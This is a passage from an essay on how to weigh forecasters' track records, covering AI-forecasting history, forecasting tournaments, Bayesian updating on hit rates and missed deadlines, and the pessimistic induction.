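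Landau-Taylor has the better historical evidence, including dated books and speeches. But he selected fears that became popular, and he mentions others that didn't, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanotechnology. If fears spread because they are vivid, as he argues, the popular ones may be less accurate than technical warnings in general. He also includes pollution, although he says most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s. And if a prophecy of this kind had come true, there might have been nobody left to write the essay.

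Landau-Taylor complains that careful authors describe only possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong. This is often fair, but one of his examples, a scenario about the arrival of very capable AI, did include dates that readers will be able to check. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor also accepts that the pattern can't settle any particular case, and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

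Much of the disagreement between the two essays is about how severe the predicted harm must turn out to be for a warning to count as accurate. In a 1932 debate, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than anything else to cause this. Bombers then destroyed large parts of many cities, but civilisation survived. By algon33's standard Baldwin gave an accurate warning, and by Landau-Taylor's he made a failed prophecy. A grader who follows Baldwin's wording must mark the prediction wrong, but should record separately that he was right about the kind of harm.

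Neither essay provides a base rate for warnings about technology. The Effective Altruism Forum post *marcel2's quick takes* said there seemed to be no dataset of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe, and proposed that someone pay a researcher to build one. The dataset would include facts such as whether several people working on the technology thought it was dangerous. Those facts would help a great deal, because they would separate warnings like those of nuclear physicists from complaints about coffee.

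### Was AI over-hyped again and again?

A common argument against AI forecasts is that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed each time. In 2016 Muehlhauser investigated this claim by reading or skimming several histories of the field and finding the original sources of many predictions.

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. By 1970 he was predicting a machine far more intelligent than any human in 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser found that a second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that do narrow commercial tasks such as configuring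 computer orders. Few people then were promising human-level AI.

If Muehlhauser is right, the history contains one large failure to forecast human-level AI, shared by a fairly small group of people, rather than a long series of independent failures. A sceptic can still use it as evidence, but it is much weaker evidence than the sceptic's argument suggests. However, Muehlhauser's findings are impressions, and he says he would like to know whether others would form the same ones from similar sources. The histories also don't fully agree. One dates the field's "dose of reality" to 1966–1973, while another calls 1975–1985 its "boomtimes".

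Muehlhauser also looked at who made the individual forecasts in a collection covering the field's history. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The finding that forecasters keep placing AI 15 to 25 years away may therefore partly reflect new groups starting to make forecasts, rather than the same people postponing their dates.

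Optimists are probably over-represented among published forecasts for two reasons. People who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it, and they have more reason to publish a date, since an article saying that nothing will happen for a century is hard to sell. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years and the other 80 expect it later. If half of the optimists and a tenth of the others publish a date, readers will see 10 forecasts within 20 years and 8 later ones, so a view held by 20% of the researchers will account for most of the published forecasts.

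A survey can correct for some of this by asking people who would not have published anything. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a question about when computers would have adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. So even near the end of a period now remembered for its hype, nearly three quarters expected to wait more than 20 years. About 59% were still too early, which is poor but much better than one would guess from the famous quotations. The survey can't correct for optimists being more likely to join the field.

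### Making a fairer list

Ines can avoid some of these problems by deciding which forecasts to count before she looks at any. Her rule might cover every sentence in her articles and sent emails from 2015 to 2025 that says what a technology will do by a given year. She then counts everything that fits, including forecasts that now seem too dull to mention. If she wants to add a prediction someone else attributes to her, she should find the original and read the paragraphs around it. She should group the results by what she predicted, so that each success appears alongside the false alarms of the same kind.

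She also needs to record where she said nothing. She could take someone else's list of important developments, such as a magazine's annual reviews, and mark whether she predicted each one, denied it or was silent. Silence should have its own column because it isn't a wrong forecast. Suppose that of 12 developments she predicted 3, denied 1 and never mentioned 8. Her 4 out of 15 measures how often her forecasts come true, while 3 out of 12 measures how many of the important developments she predicted.

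The same applies to a group of experts. In the invented example of 100 researchers, a reader who sees only the 18 published dates would conclude that 56% of the field expects AI within 20 years. If she also knows that the other 82 published nothing, she can work out that the true share is between 10% and 92%. To narrow that range, somebody has to ask those 82 when they expect AI.

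## Checking whether near-term accuracy carries over to large, distant changes

Even a complete and fairly scored list of Ines's resolved forecasts would mostly contain ones that looked only a few years ahead, because those have had time to resolve. To use the list as evidence about how reliable her forecasts for 2040 are, she has to assume that people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. The research group Rethink Priorities considers this a reasonable starting point, since forecasting skill seems to carry over between topics, but says the correlation between short-range and long-range skill still needs investigating.

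### Accuracy lasts from one year to the next

The best evidence that forecasting skill exists comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 members of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Over two years, IARPA set 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. Forecasters tried an average of 121 questions each.

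After the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each, the researchers picked out the 100 most accurate forecasters and the 100 least accurate. These early results did identify better forecasters, since the top group still scored better on the remaining 174 questions, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. But if the scores on each question followed a bell curve, a random member of the top group would beat a random member of the bottom group only about 65% of the time on any single question.

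Unlike luck, working conditions might explain a gap that lasts for two years. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some people to teams, and those people were more accurate. Anyone who stayed in a team kept that advantage. But the correlation between teamwork and accuracy was 0.30, so teamwork accounts for only about 9% of the variation in people's average scores.

The same people also tended to do well across regions, types of answer and lengths of time that questions stayed open. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extend a record to new subjects, but even the longer questions were fairly short-term. The average question stayed open for 109 days, and none stayed open for more than 418.

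After each year, the Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and moved them into elite teams. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the correlation in accuracy between years as 0.65. With that correlation, someone who was two standard deviations better than average in the first year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the second, because part of any outstanding score is luck.

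*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not regress toward the mean as expected in either of two consecutive years, whereas AI Impacts mentions some decline. Superforecasters worked in elite teams, which may be part of the explanation. If working with other excellent forecasters made them more accurate, that gain could have offset the loss of their earlier good luck. A superforecaster's record would then partly measure her team's contribution and overstate how well she forecasts alone.

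### How many questions it takes

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, gives a rough idea of how many questions must resolve before past scores are useful. In the 2018 season, one research team followed 326 volunteers through 188 geopolitical questions and repeatedly used the results so far to predict who would do well on later questions. Once 20 questions had resolved, what people had done in the tournament predicted their later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. But until about 40 had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better predictor than their past accuracy. People who forecast often were mostly revising their answers, and people who revise often tend to be more accurate.

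After 80 questions, a model that combined past performance with the tests and some personal details explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. That figure uses scores adjusted for how hard each question was and how close to its deadline people answered. With a simpler average that ignored timing, the model explained only 34%. In the 2019 season, when the forecasters were paid online workers, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start, but the same kind of model explained only 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

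These are the numbers of questions resolved in the whole tournament. The 2018 volunteers answered only 14 each on average, about as many as the 15 forecasts Ines has resolved. But she can learn less about her skill from her 15 forecasts than she could from 15 tournament questions. Hundreds of other people answered the tournament's questions, so researchers could tell whether a good score came from skill or from easy questions. Nobody else forecast the questions on Ines's list, and several of her misses had the same cause.

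*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the standard way to find skilled forecasters. An organiser starts with thousands of people, asks at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeps the top 2%. This doesn't work when the questions take years to resolve, so the paper also discusses substitutes. One is to score people by how close their forecasts are to the group's consensus, which an organiser can do immediately.

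Scoring forecasters by how close they are to the group consensus may work well when the consensus is good and individual differences are mostly noise. It is a risky way to choose forecasters of a transformative technology, because if the whole group expects too little change, people who share the mistake will score better than anyone who sees it.

### What happens over ten or twenty-five years

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a study that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, with clear wording, stated probabilities and a baseline. He found none. He also commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier study had unusually open methods, but he found its results hard to learn from too, partly because some forecasts were vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use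 between 1972 and 1988. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. For example, two sources disagreed substantially about how many Americans were over 14 in 2000.

Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's work came closest to testing long-range accuracy. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project covered one to six months, so it offered little evidence. An earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, had asked specialists about events from one to 25 years away. Muehlhauser notes that their accuracy moved towards chance over longer periods, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the common claim that the project showed expert accuracy falling to chance after five years. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had resolved and none of the 25-year ones, so the project couldn't support any claim about accuracy at those ranges.

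The 25-year forecasts were ready to score in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used questions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. They chose things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing in 25 years, because they wanted questions that a knowledgeable person had a reasonable chance of getting right. Naming the American president 25 years ahead would have been too hard, and judging whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely to get the bomb would have been too easy.

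Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. Accuracy also declined faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage over short periods. This is the most useful finding for someone like Ines, because she can check now whether specialists forecast the next few years of a subject better than other people do. If they do, their long-range forecasts may hold up better too.

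This is only one study, however, and the paper openly acknowledges its defects. Few people expected to find any skill at 25 years, so the questions were something of an afterthought. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed, and the forecasters had little time to think. The study counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity, which doesn't test what they knew. Above all, the questions were about slow, familiar kinds of change, so success on them is weak evidence that someone can forecast a transformative technology, which would be a fast and unfamiliar kind of change.

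Tetlock and colleagues also explain why a person can be accurate at one distance and wrong at another. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year compounds to a 63.4% chance over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

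Suppose two people both give an event a 4% chance in the next five years and expect the risk to stay constant. That implies about an 18% chance over 25 years, but one of them says 18% and the other says 6%. Their five-year records are identical, so those records can't show whose 25-year forecast to believe. Errors can also cancel. If the true chance is 20% every five years, it is 67% over 25 years. A forecaster who says 50% for five years and 60% for 25 will score badly on the first forecast and fairly well on the second, because she overestimated the five-year risk and then failed to compound it correctly.

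(The formula isn't right for every technology. The chance that someone builds a new machine usually grows as the parts it needs become available, so a constant risk per period would underestimate the later years.)

The study also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had got the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Neither event was absurdly improbable. In any record of rare events, a few large ones can dominate the score, and the forecasters who come out ahead may do so because of which ones happened to occur.

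### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has tried to directly compare short-range accuracy with beliefs about the far future. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. They worked through four stages of discussion, and the tournament rewarded both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

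By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

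The groups had similar totals but differed greatly on AI. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
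| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better, but they were surprised as well. Their advantage may show that specialist knowledge helps in forecasting AI, as it did with nuclear weapons, or experts may simply share an optimism about new technology. The second explanation is plausible because experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where their forecasts were further from the outcome. For 2024, the experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

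Perhaps the experts knew more about AI, or perhaps specialists in any technology expect more from it than outsiders do, and AI happened to be a field where the higher expectations were right. There are too few published examples to tell which explanation is correct. The four AI results also aren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend method.

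The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many forecasting questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. A person who always expects things to stay the same will look skilled on such questions but would be badly wrong about a transformative technology.

### Did the accurate forecasters agree about the far future?

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust, but it found no way to do so. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

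These data don't support the popular arguments that the best forecasters dismiss the danger from AI or that they take it especially seriously. But they also don't prove that forecasting skill is limited to the near future. With 169 people, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

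The correlation between forecasters' accuracy and the size of their estimates can also be zero when skill does carry over. Suppose that the right estimate of some risk is 5%, that accurate forecasters all say about 5%, and that half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half 9%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation is zero, even though the accurate forecasters are closer to the right estimate. A better test would check whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than the rest do. Persistent wide disagreement among them would show that their shared skill isn't enough to determine the answer, though agreement wouldn't prove them right.

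The near-term results could still matter indirectly for long-run risk. Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that AI with human-level or transformative abilities would arrive by 2070, so their estimates depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. They underestimated that speed over three years. If they are making the same mistake about when such AI will arrive, they should raise their estimates of the risk, even though they were as accurate as anyone else across all 38 questions.

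The argument has a gap because progress on mathematics tests may be weak evidence of when AI will be able to do everything people do, and someone could revise one forecast without revising the other. But the argument uses the relevant part of the track record, as the previous sections recommend, rather than an overall score that combines forecasts about mathematics and hydrogen.

### Later evidence from the institute

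The institute has since begun surveying a standing panel of experts on AI. The 2026 results suggest that the median expert is again underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. If so, experts didn't correct their forecasts enough after the surprise of 2022–2025, although they had been the less surprised group. It would also be sensible to check any new forecast of a benchmark score against the trend line, which individuals failed to beat in the tournament.

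Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than other groups do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute on when AI systems will beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters' results from 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters do this kind of forecasting themselves, so their shorter estimate may reflect knowledge that the others lack. Or they may have become less cautious about AI in general after the earlier misses. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in how people read these numbers, but the numbers don't make its business look good.

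More of the original tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, the experts will have given it nine times the probability that superforecasters did, which would count seriously against the superforecasters. If it doesn't, the question will barely distinguish the two groups, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts gave it 91%.

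The institute will also be able to use the 2030 questions to check whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over five to eight. This step is missing from most arguments based on a short-range record, and it's much easier to test than accuracy over a century.

### Bryan Caplan's bets

Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved bets, which is about as good a record as anyone could have. Recognising unrealistic claims to bet against takes some judgement, and unlike most pundits, he risked losing money if he was wrong.

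Caplan's betting record is weaker evidence of his ability to foresee large changes. If each of his bets had a 95% chance of success, he would win all 23 about 31% of the time, and if each had a 99% chance, about 79% of the time. A person could therefore have a good chance of such a record by always betting on the ordinary outcome. To judge how much Caplan's forecasts improved on informed opinion, we would need to know the odds of each bet and what informed people thought at the time, because winning at even odds when everyone else gives you a 95% chance shows only that your opponent was careless.

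A forecaster with a perfect record can still be wrong about the next bet. If the bets were independent and equally risky, someone with a 12% chance of losing each one would still win 23 in a row about one time in twenty. And if a transformative technology arrives only once, someone who always bets against it will win every bet until it arrives.

One of Caplan's bets shows where this approach is weakest. In early 2023, after ChatGPT had done badly on an economics exam he had written, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on most of his exams by early 2029. Within months a newer model, GPT-4, got an A on one of them. That didn't settle the bet, which covered several exams, but it showed that Caplan had badly misjudged how fast AI was improving.

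Caplan's other wins are still decent evidence that he can spot exaggerated claims in economics and politics, where things usually do stay much the same. The exam is evidence that his habit of doubting such claims works badly for AI capabilities, and so is the 2.3% probability that superforecasters gave to an Olympiad gold medal. The exam doesn't show that AI will transform the economy, because Caplan could be wrong about exams and still right that firms and governments change slowly.

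### Can any record support a probability of extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no track record can validate a forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no past frequency to compare the probability with, and nobody could score the forecast if it came true. A good record on elections or wars isn't enough, because a person can be accurate about ordinary events and still consistently overestimate very rare ones.

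Such an error would barely change a forecaster's Brier score. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and she says 1%, ten times too much. By the formula given earlier, her expected score gets worse by the square of 0.009, or about 0.00008, which is too small to detect in a normal record. Counting events works better but requires a great many of them. If she gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none would happen is 5% if her figure was right and 74% if the true figure was 0.1%. Few people have made 300 forecasts of that kind, and none of those forecasts was about human extinction.

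The objection is correct that a track record can't validate the final number, but this applies to reassuring numbers too. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and no track record could establish that either. A lack of validation is as much a reason to ignore their estimate as to ignore one of 10%. A government that ignores both still has to decide how much to spend on precautions.

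A forecaster can reply that she doesn't need to validate the whole estimate at once. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasting with the work of structural engineers, who can't say when a particular house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk grows with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. A forecast of catastrophe from AI similarly depends on whether someone builds AI much more capable than today's, whether people give it power or fail to stop it from taking power, and whether it then uses that power in a way that kills everyone. She can use her record to test her forecasts about how fast capabilities grow and some of her forecasts about whether companies keep control of the systems they run. If she was repeatedly wrong about those, in either direction, she would have a weaker case for her overall estimate.

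Under this reply, track records can count for or against parts of the argument, but not the last step, which has no resolved cases and may be the one people disagree about most. Suppose two forecasters agree on a 50% chance of AI that could overpower humanity this century. One puts the chance that such an AI would kill everyone at 20% and the other at 0.2%, so their overall probabilities of that outcome are 10% and 0.1%. They could have identical, excellent records on everything anyone can check beforehand and still differ by a factor of 100.

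## Calculating how far a record should move a present forecast

When a record is relevant to a claim, a reader still has to decide how many percentage points it should move their forecast. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this, but the result can depend heavily on assumptions the reader made before looking at the record.

### Four hits out of ten

A forecaster called Petra gave ten events an 80% chance each, and four happened. She now gives a 90% chance that robots will do most warehouse work by 2040.

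If Petra is calibrated, her 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. Suppose that the only alternative is that she is overconfident and they come true 40% of the time. A calibrated forecaster would get exactly four out of ten about 0.55% of the time, and an overconfident one about 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of overconfidence is:

(0.4/0.8)⁴ × (0.6/0.2)⁶ = 0.0625 × 729 ≈ 46

Each hit halves the odds that she is overconfident, and each miss triples them. A reader who started at even odds should now put the odds that she is overconfident at 46 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

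The reader then has to apply this to the new claim. Suppose it deserves 90% if she is calibrated and 50% if she is overconfident. The result is:

0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 51%

Petra's record accounts for only 19 points of the drop from 90% to 51%. The other 20 came from the reader's initial suspicion of her, because at even odds the reader already gave the claim only 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%.

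### Ten forecasts from one theory

This calculation treats the ten forecasts as independent. But suppose Petra derived all of them from one theory, that robots would get cheaper as fast as computers did, and several failed together because the theory was wrong. If the ten carry only a quarter of the information that independent forecasts would, the likelihood ratio is the fourth root of 46, or about 2.6. The probability that she is overconfident is then 72%, and the probability of her new claim is 61%.

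The quarter is a guess. Survey statisticians discount a sample whose members resemble each other by treating *n* cases as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of one third, ten forecasts count as 2.5 independent ones, or a quarter of ten, but ten outcomes are too few to measure that correlation.

It is better to model how the forecasts depend on each other. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's theory has an 80% chance of being sound. Nine in ten of her forecasts come true if it is sound and four in ten if it isn't, so 80% come true overall. Four out of ten is an ordinary result when her theory fails, which happens one time in five. If an overconfident forecaster's theories always fail, the likelihood ratio is about 5 to 1 in favor of overconfidence, and Petra's new claim gets a probability of 57%.

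When Petra's errors come from the same theory, her record is weaker evidence about her overall skill as a forecaster, but stronger evidence against her other claims based on that theory. If her warehouse claim also assumes that robots get cheaper as fast as computers, it is doubtful even if she is well calibrated in general.

### Which assumptions do the work

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the probability for the new claim.

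| Assumption | Before seeing the record | Ten independent forecasts | A quarter of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 51% | 61% |
| Odds start at 9 to 1 that she is calibrated | 86% | 57% | 81% |
| Overconfident means a hit rate of 0.6, not 0.4 | 70% | 52% | 63% |
| The claim deserves 30% if she is overconfident | 60% | 31% | 47% |

The reader's initial opinion of Petra matters little if the forecasts were independent, because a ratio of 46 to 1 outweighs it. If they were not independent, that opinion matters a great deal, and someone who initially trusted her at 9 to 1 would lower the claim by only five points.

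The alternative hit rate matters least. Choosing 0.4 was slightly unfair, because the reader picked it after seeing the result and it is the rate that best fits four hits in ten. But using 0.6 instead lowers the likelihood ratio from 46 to 20, which is still strong evidence.

With independent forecasts, once the reader is almost sure that Petra is overconfident, the answer is close to the probability the reader assumed the claim deserves in that case. Her record can't fully supply that probability. The philosopher Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, proposes adjusting one's confidence to one's known hit rate. If you have followed the weatherman in giving a 30% chance of rain, and it rained on 60% of those days, you should now say 60%. By this rule Petra's next 80% forecast becomes 40%. But ten forecasts give only a rough idea of her hit rate, and none of them was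 a 90% forecast. The reader also has to consider other evidence about warehouses. If it suggests 10%, then 50% is far too high when the forecaster is unreliable.

A 20% error rate is a reason to be 80% confident, not 50% confident. Some people overreact by treating any fallibility as a reason to put all views on an equal footing. Roush finds this mistake in creationists' complaint that nobody has proved evolution.

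### What a missed deadline shows

Petra forecast ten separate events. Many forecasters of transformative technology are instead waiting for one event, and a missed deadline is evidence about both whether it will come and when. The standard analysis is *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). A hope function gives the chance of success after a given number of failures, either at any point in the rest of the search or on the next attempt.

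Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of arriving, spread evenly over the next 50 years. Imagine 100 drawers, one for each of those years and 50 for "never", with the technology equally likely to be in any of them. If it hasn't arrived after 20 years, 80 drawers are left, and 30 of those are for years. The chance that it ever arrives has fallen from 50% to 30 in 80, or 37.5%, but the chance that it arrives in the next decade has risen from 10 in 100 to 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

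In general, if the starting probability is *L*, the period is *n* years and *i* of them have passed without success, the two functions are:

chance that it ever arrives = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

chance that it arrives next year = L/(n − iL)

A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore both be right when the sceptic becomes more doubtful with every year that passes without the technology and the enthusiast feels that its arrival is getting closer.

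People find this hard. Falk and colleagues told students that an important letter had an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk (the long-run chance) has fallen to one in three. Only one drawer is left, so the chance that it is in the next drawer (the short-run chance) is also one in three, up from one in ten for the first drawer. Other questions with the same structure were about a late-night bus. Of 61 students, 35 saw that the long-run chance falls, but only 12 of them also saw that the short-run chance rises, and nobody got the numbers right. Many kept one of the two chances fixed. One wrote that the probability was 80%, "and that's it!" Their statistics courses had apparently taught them that coin flips are independent, and they applied this to problems where the outcomes aren't.

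Adding two locked drawers to the desk helped a third of another group of 54 students solve the desk problem, but none of them could then solve the bus problem. This suggests that a forecaster shouldn't trust her intuition about an unfamiliar wait just because she understands the desk problem.

The result also depends on spreading the chance evenly over a fixed period. Falk and colleagues contrast this with a drunk man who forgets which keys he has tried. If he has the right bunch, each attempt has the same chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that he has the wrong bunch, without bringing him closer to the right key. The equivalent for a technology is a constant yearly chance.

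| View of the technology | Ever arrives, at the start | After 20 empty years | Next decade, at the start | After 20 empty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% likely to be possible; if so, spread evenly over 50 years | 50% | 37.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 50% likely to be possible; if so, 2% a year | 50% | 40% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Certainly possible, 2% a year | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 18.3% |

An even spread suits a technology that requires engineers to work through a limited list of obstacles, because each year of work brings them closer to finishing the list. If the technology instead depends on an insight that could come in any year, a constant chance fits better. Direct evidence of progress should usually count for more than either model, since both use only the fact that the technology hasn't arrived.

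### The date that keeps moving

The right forecast date usually moves back as years pass without the technology, though critics often mock forecasters for moving theirs. If a forecaster is certain that a technology will arrive within 50 years and spreads the probability evenly over that period, her median arrival date is 25 years away. After 20 years without the technology, the median is 15 years away, so it has moved back ten years, or half a year for every year she waited. If the chance that a technology arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is known and constant, the median moves back a full year for every year of waiting.

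If she doesn't know the yearly chance, her forecast can justifiably move even faster, because each empty year suggests that the chance is low. The online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter quotes a model of this kind that Muehlhauser and Salamon made for AI in 2012. They treated each year since the field's founding conference in 1956 as a toss of a coin of unknown bias that had never come up "AI". If the yearly chance were 10%, the probability of 56 empty years would be only 0.3%. If it were 1%, they would be unsurprising, and if it were one in a million, they would be nearly certain. The wait is therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but it favours one in a million over 1% by less than two to one. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered this only as a starting point, and the answer depends on the year from which one starts counting.

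Suppose a forecaster says every January that there is an even chance of human-level AI within 20 years. Her forecasts are consistent with each other, because they amount to a constant chance of about 3.4% a year. But at that rate, the chance of going 60 years without human-level AI is only 12.5%. At 1% a year, it is 55%. If 60 years pass without it, that evidence favours the 1% forecast over hers by a little over four to one.

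That counts against her, but only modestly. By then the 20 years have passed for about 40 of her announcements. A critic who counts these as 40 separate failures makes the same mistake as someone who treats Petra's ten forecasts as independent, because all 40 were about when one thing would happen.

### The argument from false theories

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar argument about scientific theories, called the pessimistic induction. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists a dozen theories that were once successful and well confirmed, but whose central terms, we now believe, refer to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston in chemistry and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Fresnel's ether theory implied that a disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle, and an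 experiment confirmed it. Laudan concludes that a theory's success does not justify thinking it even approximately true. Others go further and conclude that today's successful theories are probably false.

The argument against forecasters of transformative technology has the same form. Earlier forecasters also had persuasive arguments and were wrong, so a persuasive argument today is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

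Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objects that the pessimistic induction leaves out base rates. If true theories used to be rare, most successful theories would have been false even if success was a reliable sign of truth. For forecasts, suppose that informed readers accept 90% of true claims that a great technology is 20 years away, and 10% of false ones. If 20 of 1,000 such claims are true, the readers accept 18 true claims and 98 false ones, so 84% of the claims they accept are false. If 500 are true, they accept 450 true claims and 50 false ones, so 10% are false. The readers' judgement is equally good in both cases. A long list of failed forecasts that once persuaded informed readers may therefore show only that few great technologies were close at the time.

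*On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi, 2005) defends Laudan. Finding out how often false theories succeed requires counting the false theories that failed, and Saatsi doubts that anyone can say which ones to count. The count might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything that journals have published. He also points out that Lewis's defence of present theories requires true theories to be much more common now than before, and that Lewis doesn't explain why they would be.

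Both replies apply to forecasts, and the second is more important. To answer her predecessors' failures, a forecaster needs evidence that the technology is closer now, such as machines that already do part of the work. It isn't enough to say that the base rate may have changed. If she has that evidence, Lewis's point is a good defence, since the chance that a technology is 20 years away can change much more clearly than the chance that a physical theory is true.

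Ignoring base rates can also make a forecaster look better than they are. Some philosophers argue that science's success would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* discusses Colin Howson's 2000 charge that this argument commits the base rate fallacy. Someone who infers from a few striking hits that a forecaster must understand the future is open to the same objection, as the earlier example of bold and cautious forecasters showed.

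Marc Lange, whose argument Saatsi also discusses, found a different error. A new director learns that the company's board has changed members 240 times in ten years, and infers that most of the ten directors will soon be gone. But the changes may all have involved one seat, while the other nine directors stayed. In the same way, hundreds of failed forecasts about one technology, such as fusion, are little evidence about forecasts of others. Saatsi thinks the objection doesn't affect Laudan's argument, which doesn't predict that today's theories will be replaced. The objection does apply to forecasts, where the question is whether the next one will fail.

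### Has the forecaster learned anything?

To judge whether past failures count against a present claim, Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, asks whether they would have been different if the claim were true. Kepler's predecessors were wrong about the shape of the planets' orbits, but they would have made the same mistake whether or not Kepler was right about ellipses, so their failures were no evidence against him. A person who keeps telling you falsehoods is different, because a more honest or competent person would have told you something true by now. The falsehoods are evidence of a lasting defect that probably affects the person's next statement too.

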